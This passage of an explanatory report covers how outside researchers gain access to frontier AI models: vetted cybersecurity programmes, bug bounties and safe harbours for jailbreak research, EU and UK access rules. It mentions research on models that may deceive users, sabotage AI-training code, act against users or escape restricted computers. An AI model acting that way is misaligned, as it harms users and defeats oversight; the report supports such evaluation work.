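| Who checks a server before a request | The user's device, against the public log | Google's internal systems |
| Research copy | Runs on a researcher's own Mac | None announced |

Google has since narrowed the gap. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September the company published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

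In the same announcement, Google says it plans to let its assistant remember information between sessions, in encrypted storage that only the user's devices can unlock. This makes the privacy promise harder to check. If a system is supposed to keep nothing, a researcher can test it by looking for data that remains after a request. With a memory, some data is supposed to remain, so the researcher has to establish that the keys never leave the user's control except when a server needs them.

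Google is also working on a way for outsiders to test a model's behaviour. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, which run an outside evaluator's questions through Google's model inside protected hardware. Google can't see the questions, so it can't prepare the model for them, and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. This gives the evaluator better evidence about the model's answers than a log of server software could. The method doesn't reveal how Google trained the model, and an evaluator can use it only if Google agrees to supply the model.

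## Vetting researchers: the AI companies' access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their models with looser cybersecurity filters, much as Apple chooses who may borrow a research phone. Applicants must pass the company's review, prove who they are and, in most cases, let the company keep a record of what they ask. These access programmes are the main exception available to red-teamers.

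### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, while Project Glasswing handled access to Mythos. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the company merged the two on 6 October.

The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Individuals can join only the lowest, Defense Access. The table is based on Anthropic's rules as of early December.

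| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
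| Evidence beyond identity | A description of the work | Proof of a security programme, or of standing as a testing firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
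| Users | No default limit for organisations; one person for individuals | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

In-house red teams must supply the most paperwork. They must show that their employer runs a security programme, for instance with an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. They must name their leader, give their approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. They also need qualifications such as OSCP (a practical hacking exam), public examples of their work, or a redacted test report. A testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability.

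Members must let Anthropic retain their data, and by default its staff can review conversations that an automatic monitor flags. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

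The US government helps review every new application for Specialized Access. Glasswing's members moved into that tier without needing new approval for current models. In October Anthropic also listed grounds on which it may reject an organisation, even a competent one, at any tier. These include the laws where the organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or police customers.

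From 15 December 2026, Defense Access members will need a phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, and will no longer be able to use API keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential. A company that runs its tools in the cloud can probably arrange this fairly easily, but a lone researcher with a script on a laptop may find it harder and might have to use Claude's own apps.

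### What approval unlocks

The tiers differ greatly in how much they block. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports the results of Anthropic's own test on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. The ordinary filter stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. The Defense Access filter stopped 46 of 50 trials. The Red Team filter stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

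An independent penetration tester with Defense Access can therefore expect the filter to stop most attacks of this kind, even ones a client has authorised. Anthropic intended that result. An individual deciding whether to apply would also want to know how often the filter interrupts the defensive work that Defense Access is supposed to allow, but the test doesn't measure this.

Individuals could get broader permission for offensive work before October. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026), a German security researcher, describes applying to the earlier version of the programme from a private account after a filter interrupted one of his programming sessions. He showed photo ID, described his work, and pointed to his blog and public profiles. The portal then listed basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as the uses approval would unlock. Members from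 that period keep their old terms for the models they already had. Someone applying alone today gets Mythos, a stronger model, but cannot get permission for red teaming.

### OpenAI's programme since February

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through an automatic identity check. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in a scheme that admitted people by invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

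In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can examine compiled programs without their source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI first gave the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participants, of which eight are banks or investment firms and most of the others are large technology or security companies. It lists smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits as recipients of free credits.

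The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and more sensitive research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, Blue loosens the filters on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but an individual using the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same filters as everybody else. Organisations with Red get looser filters on Astra and can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. They need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

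OpenAI lets members work on systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, whereas Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. Neither company lets members pass their access on to customers.

An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device used for logging in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to meet the requirement. The key must itself pass attestation by sending signed information about its model when the user registers it, and OpenAI rejects at least two models by name. Most researchers can pass this check by buying an accepted key, whatever operating system they use.

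Altered equipment could still count against them elsewhere in the review. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also looks at trust signals such as "device health". If that includes the state of the operating system, a tinkerer might fail because of it and never find out why. As with OpenAI's checks on organisations, support staff can't override or explain the result.

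In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant reported passing the document check but being refused anyway. A staff member replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals. Under the current instructions, some applicants may get another attempt.

Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had been a member since April. Their work email address was ineligible for the account-security setting that individuals must now switch on. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal address, but the new account failed verification even though the same person had passed the document check. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical error in its verification process caused it to remove some individual members' access, and that they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.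 These cases show that a researcher can lose access without anyone having found fault with their work, though they don't establish how often verification fails.

### How many people get in

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including law enforcement and defence organisations. It gave no number for applications or refusals, so nobody outside the company can calculate the approval rate. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the approvals went to independent researchers.

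Anthropic's programme rules contain no counts of applicants, approvals or refusals. The only indication of numbers is that high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. The company has disclosed more about results. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal. Todd adds that the figure comes from a survey of some partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many they had patched.

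### Five applicants

The published rules are detailed enough to predict how Anthropic would treat particular people. The five people below are invented. Meeting the rules doesn't guarantee approval.

| Applicant | Likely result | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-bounty hunter with a passport | Defense Access | Individuals can apply, and independent bounty work counts as internal use |
| Pseudonymous red-teamer | Defense Access at most | Only organisations can get Red Team Access, and every applicant must show a document |
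| Two-person testing firm registered nine months ago | Defense Access now; Red Team Access if it has a recognised proof | A firm without such a proof must have been registered for a year |
| University group studying model misbehaviour | Little that helps its research | The programme adjusts only cybersecurity filters |
| Open-source maintainer | Defense Access | The rules name maintainers as eligible individuals |

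A bug-bounty hunter needs little more than a passport, a paid plan and a secure login. Claims Journal described eligible individual researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities, but the current rules don't require one. The hunter must follow the bounty scheme's terms and can't do the work for a client. Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, but exploit development belongs to the tier above, so a hunter whose bounty scheme pays only for a working exploit would be close to the limit of what Defense Access allows.

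The red-teamer can keep using a pseudonym in public, since the document goes only to Anthropic and its contractor. A record built under the pseudonym won't help unless the applicant reveals the connection. A person working alone can't get Red Team Access, even with a passport and a famous record. Setting up a company would in principle make the red-teamer eligible, but the requirements for company devices and background checks would then apply.

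For the two-person firm, the three months may matter less than they seem. The one-year rule applies only to smaller firms without a recognised proof, and one recent credit for a catalogued vulnerability, in the firm's own name, counts as one. Without a credit, the firm must wait three months and then show a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months, and both its testers must hold offensive security certifications. The firm also needs a further approval to test for clients, because Red Team Access by itself covers only a member's own systems. Testing for clients counts as a managed service, in which the firm's staff run the model and the client sees only the finished report. Serving clients without that approval is grounds for removal.

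The university group can easily apply as an organisation and verify its identity, but its research topic may be a problem. If it wants to test whether a model sabotages work on AI training code, Anthropic could decide that this isn't security work and refuse. Anthropic could also approve the group for Defense Access, but its limits on AI-development requests would still apply. The group would benefit only where its experiments involve hacking, such as testing whether a model would break out of a restricted computer. The data-retention rule is also awkward, since the company whose model is under study would hold a copy of the test questions. Google's double-blind method avoids that problem.

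The maintainer may not need the programme for routine checks, because anyone can use the public models to look for flaws in their own source code. Defense Access helps with confirming a flaw or analysing malicious code that someone has submitted. It covers only the maintainer who applied, so a colleague on the same project has to apply too. Cost could also be an obstacle, because the free plan is excluded and the cheapest paid plan requires extra usage credits for Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the company had set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but these go to organisations that help maintainers.

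### Research that neither programme covers

Anthropic's programme changes only the company's cybersecurity filters, and its biology safeguards still apply in every tier. OpenAI's programme also covers only authorised cybersecurity work. Neither relaxes limits on AI-development research, such as the one Anthropic put on Fable 5, and no other programme with open applications appears to. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* set out plans to prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers and "safety testers". The tiers that replaced Glasswing have no category for people who test the safety of AI models.

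*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026 with a long discussion beneath it, gives the fullest account of what outside safety researchers want. The post argues for parity, meaning that outsiders should be able to use the same models as the companies' own staff. It describes five ways they could fall behind:

- the company never releases its best model
- it releases the model months after its staff start using it
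- filters block requests that staff can make freely
- outsiders can't afford enough use, or reach a rate limit
- outsiders can't fine-tune the model (train it further) for their own task

The post's author was not very worried about filters and had not seen safety researchers complain about them, but several replied with complaints. One said that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for their work on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Another, at Forethought, reported fairly frequent blocks during about five days of using Fable 5, although they were reviewing documents and thinking through strategy. The biology filter may have caused some of those blocks.

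A commenter from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, wrote that permanent Fable safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". METR needs to know how well a model carries out AI research, and it would underestimate the danger if a filter passed such requests to a weaker model. According to one statement in the same discussion, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to Fable without its limits on AI research. Another participant could not recall any programme for removing those limits comparable to the ones for cybersecurity. These remarks date from mid-2026, and arrangements may have changed privately since then.

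Looser filters would not meet every need. One commenter distinguished using a model to speed up research from studying the model itself. Someone studying the model benefits much more from fine-tuning it, reading its internal activity, or writing the start of its answer to see how it continues. The cybersecurity programmes offer none of these by default.

Delay could become more costly if AI progress speeds up. Let *U*(*t*) be the factor by which the best model available at time *t* speeds up software research. If outsiders get each model *d* months late, insiders have an advantage of

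*U*(*t*) / *U*(*t* − *d*).

The post's values come from the AI Futures model, which forecasts that *U* will reach 84 in February 2029 and 1,700 three months later. With a three-month delay, outsiders would have 9 and 84 on those dates, so the insiders' advantage would grow from about 9 times to about 20 times with no change in the delay. The author expects these figures to overstate the gap, since outsiders often do other kinds of work that models speed up less. The forecast is also very uncertain. Even so, if each month brings a larger proportional improvement than the last, the same delay puts outsiders further behind.

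Companies can grant exceptional access when they want to. According to the same discussion, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for a pre-release evaluation. But METR got this access through its own agreement with OpenAI. There is no application form for a university group that OpenAI doesn't already know to request the same access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised outside researchers broader, "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In December Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot examining whether its models might act against users and whether its safeguards would detect it. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according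 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That outcome would be worse than it sounds, because a company can still say that an outside group examined its models.

### The case for vetting

Vetting lets a company loosen a filter for some people without loosening it for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers and ten criminals want help writing exploits. A blanket block refuses them all. A review that admits 80% of the researchers and 10% of the criminals lets in 800 researchers and one criminal. The company also has each approved user's name and a record of their requests, and can cut off one account without shutting out the rest. Hardware keys help keep anyone else from taking over an approved account.

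In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI presents identity and background checks as one layer on top of its other safeguards, and concedes that they won't stop all misuse. Some of the people who have to go through vetting also support it. Van de Meer thinks it's right that not everyone can use a model for intrusions, and would have worried more if there had been no barrier.

The 200 researchers whom the invented review refuses are no worse off than under a blanket block, but they may be worse off than if there were no programme. A company with a vetted route can assume that serious users have somewhere to go, and then block more on the public model. Anthropic's public models now block most cybersecurity work. Without the programme, Anthropic might have had to build a more precise filter sooner, or might have kept the models from the general public, as it first did with Mythos. Outsiders can't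 tell which, but a company that wants credit for its access programme should be able to show that the programme hasn't made the public filter stricter.

The benefits to the public are also less certain than the total of 129,000 vulnerabilities suggests, because a vetted researcher's discovery of a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the flaw is repaired. Todd cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who examined a separate set of 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Only 202 of them (0.8%) were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record, though many repairs were probably under way or unrecorded.

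Anthropic also reaches defenders without vetting each of them for direct use of Mythos. Its Claude Security product runs the model on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Misuse is much harder because the customer never gives Mythos instructions. The product suits a company that wants its software repaired, but it is useless to someone who wants to examine Mythos.

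### When the company chooses its own examiners

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, accepts that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly. But it objects that a private company is making "unilateral decisions" about which critical systems get defended first, while people who had no say will suffer from its mistakes. The government's role in Specialized Access only partly addresses this objection, because it adds a second reviewer of applications but neither reviewer is accountable to the hospitals and utilities that end up waiting.

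The severity of the conflict of interest depends on what the researcher studies. Anthropic has little reason to care what a bug bounty hunter it admits finds on a bank's website. But a safety researcher may find that the company's model deceives people or that its safeguards don't work, which gives the company a direct interest in who does the research and how much they see. So the companies have open, fairly detailed application routes for the work that threatens them least, and they handle work that could embarrass them through private agreements.

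There is no public evidence that either company has used its cybersecurity programme to punish a critic. But a company can influence its examiners without refusing anyone access. In the discussion of model access, some participants asked why METR could not say whether it had Fable without the limits on AI research. One defended the silence, arguing that other groups would start asking for the same access and that evaluators were "relying solely on [the companies'] goodwill". Another replied that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them. The METR commenter pointed out that METR keeps editorial control over its reports and always states which version of a model it tested. These practices protect what METR publishes, but a company can still withhold a model from it.

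## Protecting researchers from bans and lawsuits, and giving them a right of access

An outside evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can be sued, banned or simply refused a model. A different protection deals with each of these:

- A promise not to sue removes the threat of a lawsuit, but the company can still close the researcher's account.
- A promise not to close accounts lets the researcher keep using whatever the company offers its customers.
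- A duty to provide access makes the company supply something it might prefer to withhold, such as internal records or an unreleased model.

The artist Reid Southen needed protection from bans when Midjourney banned him for checking whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a right of access in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies not to show the institute their new models.

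### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting AI researchers from bans and lawsuits. It compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of service for most of the popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get past a model's safeguards, whatever the reason. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

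Several of the companies already had safe harbours for security research. These typically protected someone who found a way into other people's accounts, but not someone who got the model to produce hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. Their account of the effects on research comes from informal discussions with colleagues who had gone ahead with the research, so it leaves out anyone who decided against it. It also can't show how common suspensions were. The survey of written policies is stronger evidence because anyone could check it.

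The proposal asks for commitments from both sides:

| Who | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Company, legal half | Bring no claim under copyright or anti-hacking law; waive terms of service that prohibit the research; say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues |
| Company, technical half | Make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts; review research proposals independently and promptly; hear appeals; restore accounts suspended by mistake |
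| Researcher | Test only the agreed systems; report flaws promptly; keep details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days; leave other people's data alone |

Under the technical half, a company also may not limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt its interests. This clause matters most to safety researchers, whose findings a company is most likely to dislike.

A company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't stop a prosecutor from charging a researcher. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime even for researchers. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

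### Criminals who say they are researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour should protect people based on what they did, judged afterwards, and not on who they are. A criminal who claims to be doing research but sells a jailbreak to fraudsters has broken the rules and can't use the protection in court.

This works well for protection from lawsuits. A promise not to sue doesn't give anyone access to anything, so a criminal gains very little by pretending to qualify. It also suits researchers who work under a pseudonym, since they would have to explain themselves only if a dispute arose.

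It works less well for account suspensions, which companies use to stop misuse while it is happening. By the time a reviewer decides that a user was malicious, the user already has the answers. The proposal offers two ways to deal with this.

In the first, universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them access keys, and are responsible for any misuse of those keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. A company could weaken this approach by choosing only a few friendly organisations as partners.

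In the second, the company suspends accounts as usual but runs a transparent appeals process, ideally with an independent reviewer. This requires less preparation, but it works only if the company answers appeals quickly. Suppose a red-teamer has a 2% chance of suspension in any week. Over a 26-week project, the chance of at least one suspension is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. The researcher can continue the project if the company answers the appeal within two days, but may have to start again on a newer model if it takes two months.

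Neither arrangement necessarily loosens safety filters. A company could keep all the proposed commitments about accounts and leave its safety classifiers on, which would still block the relevant requests from a researcher whose account is secure.

### What the companies offer now

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but its comparison of companies comes from the 2024 survey, so it isn't separate evidence that nothing had changed since then.

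Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 promises not to sue a researcher who, "in our sole determination", has made a good-faith effort. Letting the company alone judge good faith is the condition that Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to drop. The policy does not promise to keep a researcher's account open.

It also puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope, but gives a separate email address for reporting safety problems and jailbreaks. The disclosure policy it replaced, which Anthropic (2026) closed the same day, similarly excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Someone who emails a jailbreak to that address has done what Anthropic asked. But the promise not to sue covers research conducted in accordance with the policy, and it's unclear whether that includes out-of-scope research. Anthropic probably wouldn't sue such a person, but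 a cautious university lawyer might still object.

Researchers may also have to wait to publish. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to disclose the vulnerabilities they find, but asks them to tell nobody until they have its written confirmation. Its policy refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation.

Other companies have similar rules on jailbreaks. The entries for Google and Meta come from the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), and those for OpenAI come from the company's description of its Safety Bug Bounty.

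| Company | What the bounty accepts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Outside the main bounty; reports by email |
| OpenAI | Abuse and safety risks, such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent | Only in private campaigns |
| Google, 2025 | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, theft of a model | Excluded |
| Meta, 2025 | Privacy and security problems, including extraction of training data | Outside its scope |

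Anthropic ran a separate bounty in 2025 that paid up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous questions. Researchers had to apply to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic have both required participants in their bounties for biological jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. These programmes probably make the models safer, but a researcher who wants to tell the public how easily a safeguard fails may be better off not taking part.

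OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers, whom it selects through applications. Their role is closer to contract work than to independent research. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions each project and decides who works on it, and some members contribute only five to ten hours a year.

### HackerOne's framework for AI research

In January, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research.

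The framework covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which the ordinary bounties mostly exclude. HackerOne's guidance also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to established practice. The company can't withdraw the protection afterwards because it dislikes the result.

Several gaps remain:

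- The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Someone who tests a shop's chatbot may therefore need a promise from the shop and another from the company whose model it uses.
- Adopting the framework doesn't change which systems a bounty covers, so a company could adopt it and still leave its main model off the list.
- The exemption from terms of service removes one reason to suspend an account, but the published commitments don't include keeping accounts open or restoring them.
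- HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes. A company has to choose the AI version.

The launch announcement for HackerOne's AI safe harbour framework names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the AI safe harbour field is blank. This doesn't show that Anthropic refused the framework, and Anthropic may have adopted it since, but the policy's "sole determination" wording contradicts HackerOne's guidance.

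A safe harbour badge doesn't fully settle whether a researcher is protected. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme lists it as protected by the security safe harbour, which comes with the same guidance on good faith, but the programme's text left the decision to Anthropic alone. Researchers who rely on one of these promises should read the policy as well as the badge, and keep a dated copy of both.

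### Article 40: access through a regulator

The European Union has gone further with social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data, and lets a regulator decide which researchers qualify. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates that service.

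The article creates two routes:

| | Internal data | Publicly accessible data |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The national regulator where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland's | The platform, under the Commission's supervision |
| Who can apply | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation | Researchers more widely, including those at nonprofits |
| What they receive | Data the platform would otherwise keep private | Data anyone could see on the service, in a form suitable for research |

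To get internal data, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, be able to keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The data they request must be necessary and proportionate. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health, or the platform's measures against those risks.

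The process then goes as follows:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator where the platform is based. A researcher can also go through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment.
2. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
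4. The regulator decides whether to change the request.

The Commission's detailed rules give examples of data that researchers can request, including how a platform personalises recommendations, how it moderates content, and the results of its tests of new features. The platform can contest the data requested, but it can't reject a researcher for having criticised the platform. Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes don't offer that protection, because the companies choose the members. Article 40's route to internal data still excludes some independent researchers, such as self-taught analysts with no institution, however good their work is.

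The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the first large platforms in August 2023, but researchers could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement up to the end of 2025 concerned public data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

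The fine shows that a company can be penalized for breaching a duty of access, but it came two years after the Commission opened its case against X, which is too long for a doctoral student to wait for a dataset. These cases also don't show how regulators handle applications for internal data, the process that drafters of an AI law would most want to copy.

Article 40 gives researchers data about a service. An AI version would need to let them use the model itself, preferably without its filters, so that they could measure, for example, whether it helps with cyberattacks.

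### Evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does deal with access to models. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code's chapter on safety and security asks companies to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

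- the most capable version on the market
- its written reasoning, where there is any
- the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning

The last item would meet METR's need to test models without their usual filters. The company can make an exception for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

The code combines all three protections. Companies give these evaluators access and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not misuse personal data, endanger public safety, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The company may not train its models on an evaluator's questions without permission, so a test stays useful for the next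 model.

Under the code, independent researchers can qualify without belonging to a university. But the company writes the selection criteria and picks the evaluators, and the word "adequate" gives it wide discretion. It can also set stricter conditions for the version with fewer safeguards. The ban on retaliation covers only the evaluators the company has picked, not a researcher who runs the same tests from an ordinary paid account.

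A separate part of the code asks companies to have outside evaluators assess a model's systemic risks before release. A company can skip this if it searched early enough and found no one qualified. That exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies some reason to define "qualified" narrowly.

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires companies that haven't signed it to evaluate their most capable models and reduce their risks. The Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. The Act doesn't give researchers a way to apply for access with a regulator deciding who gets it, as Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does.

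### How the UK's institute lost its early access

The dispute over the UK's AI Security Institute shows how useful voluntary access is to a well-connected applicant. The British government set up the institute in 2023, and leading companies have let it test models before release, though no law requires them to.

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. Its spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

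The reason became clearer later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays Politico's reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

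A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The UK AI Security Institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict the official, although the US may have finished its own review first.

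The request fits the executive order of June 2026, which RUSI describes as giving the US government a preview before any other trusted partner. If a company releases its model as soon as the preview ends, a foreign tester who has to wait for the preview to end gets no access before the public does.

The US administration reversed its request within three weeks, and developers could again share models with the institute, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that early testing would continue. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" of this, but also as saying, when asked whether the arrangement would last, that a country relying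 on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute has since had extensive access to at least one new model. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The report's summary doesn't date the tests, so they are weak evidence that the institute again has access to models before release.

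Neither company had made a binding promise, so neither broke one. Britain got its access back through a minister's lobbying and its close relationship with Washington. A university laboratory in the same position would have had neither, and probably nobody would have reported the refusal.

A British law might not have prevented the problem. Parliament could require companies to let the institute test a model before selling it in the UK, but if the US government told them to wait, they could comply with both governments by delaying the British release. A legal duty would still help when a company would rather not share a model. For a dispute between governments, the institute would need an agreement with the United States on when it receives new models.

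### Proposals in the United States

American proposals have dealt separately with protecting researchers and giving evaluators access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) took the idea of a safe harbour to policymakers. It pointed out that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and legal protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. The proposal would help people who test public models from their own accounts and wouldn't require companies to provide anything new.

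The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. The department could demand detailed information about a system, and a developer that deployed one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government a much stronger right of access than the UK's institute has, but independent researchers would benefit only if the programme brought them in.

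Lawmakers who want private evaluators to test AI models must also decide whether to license them. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a company has to accept any licence holder, a public licence can stop it from choosing a lenient evaluator or excluding a critical one. But the requirements could easily be too expensive for a two-person firm or a university group, and a pseudonymous researcher would almost certainly fail them. These researchers would still need a safe harbour for testing the public version of a model.

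## Keeping a route that needs no approval: open-weight models

A researcher who runs a model's downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't need protection from account bans, because there is no account. Some developers ask people to accept a licence or leave contact details before downloading, but they don't review the research. If AI companies closed every hosted model to unverified users, much of the research into how models work could continue, but independent research into the companies' own newest models would mostly stop.

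### What a researcher can do with the weights

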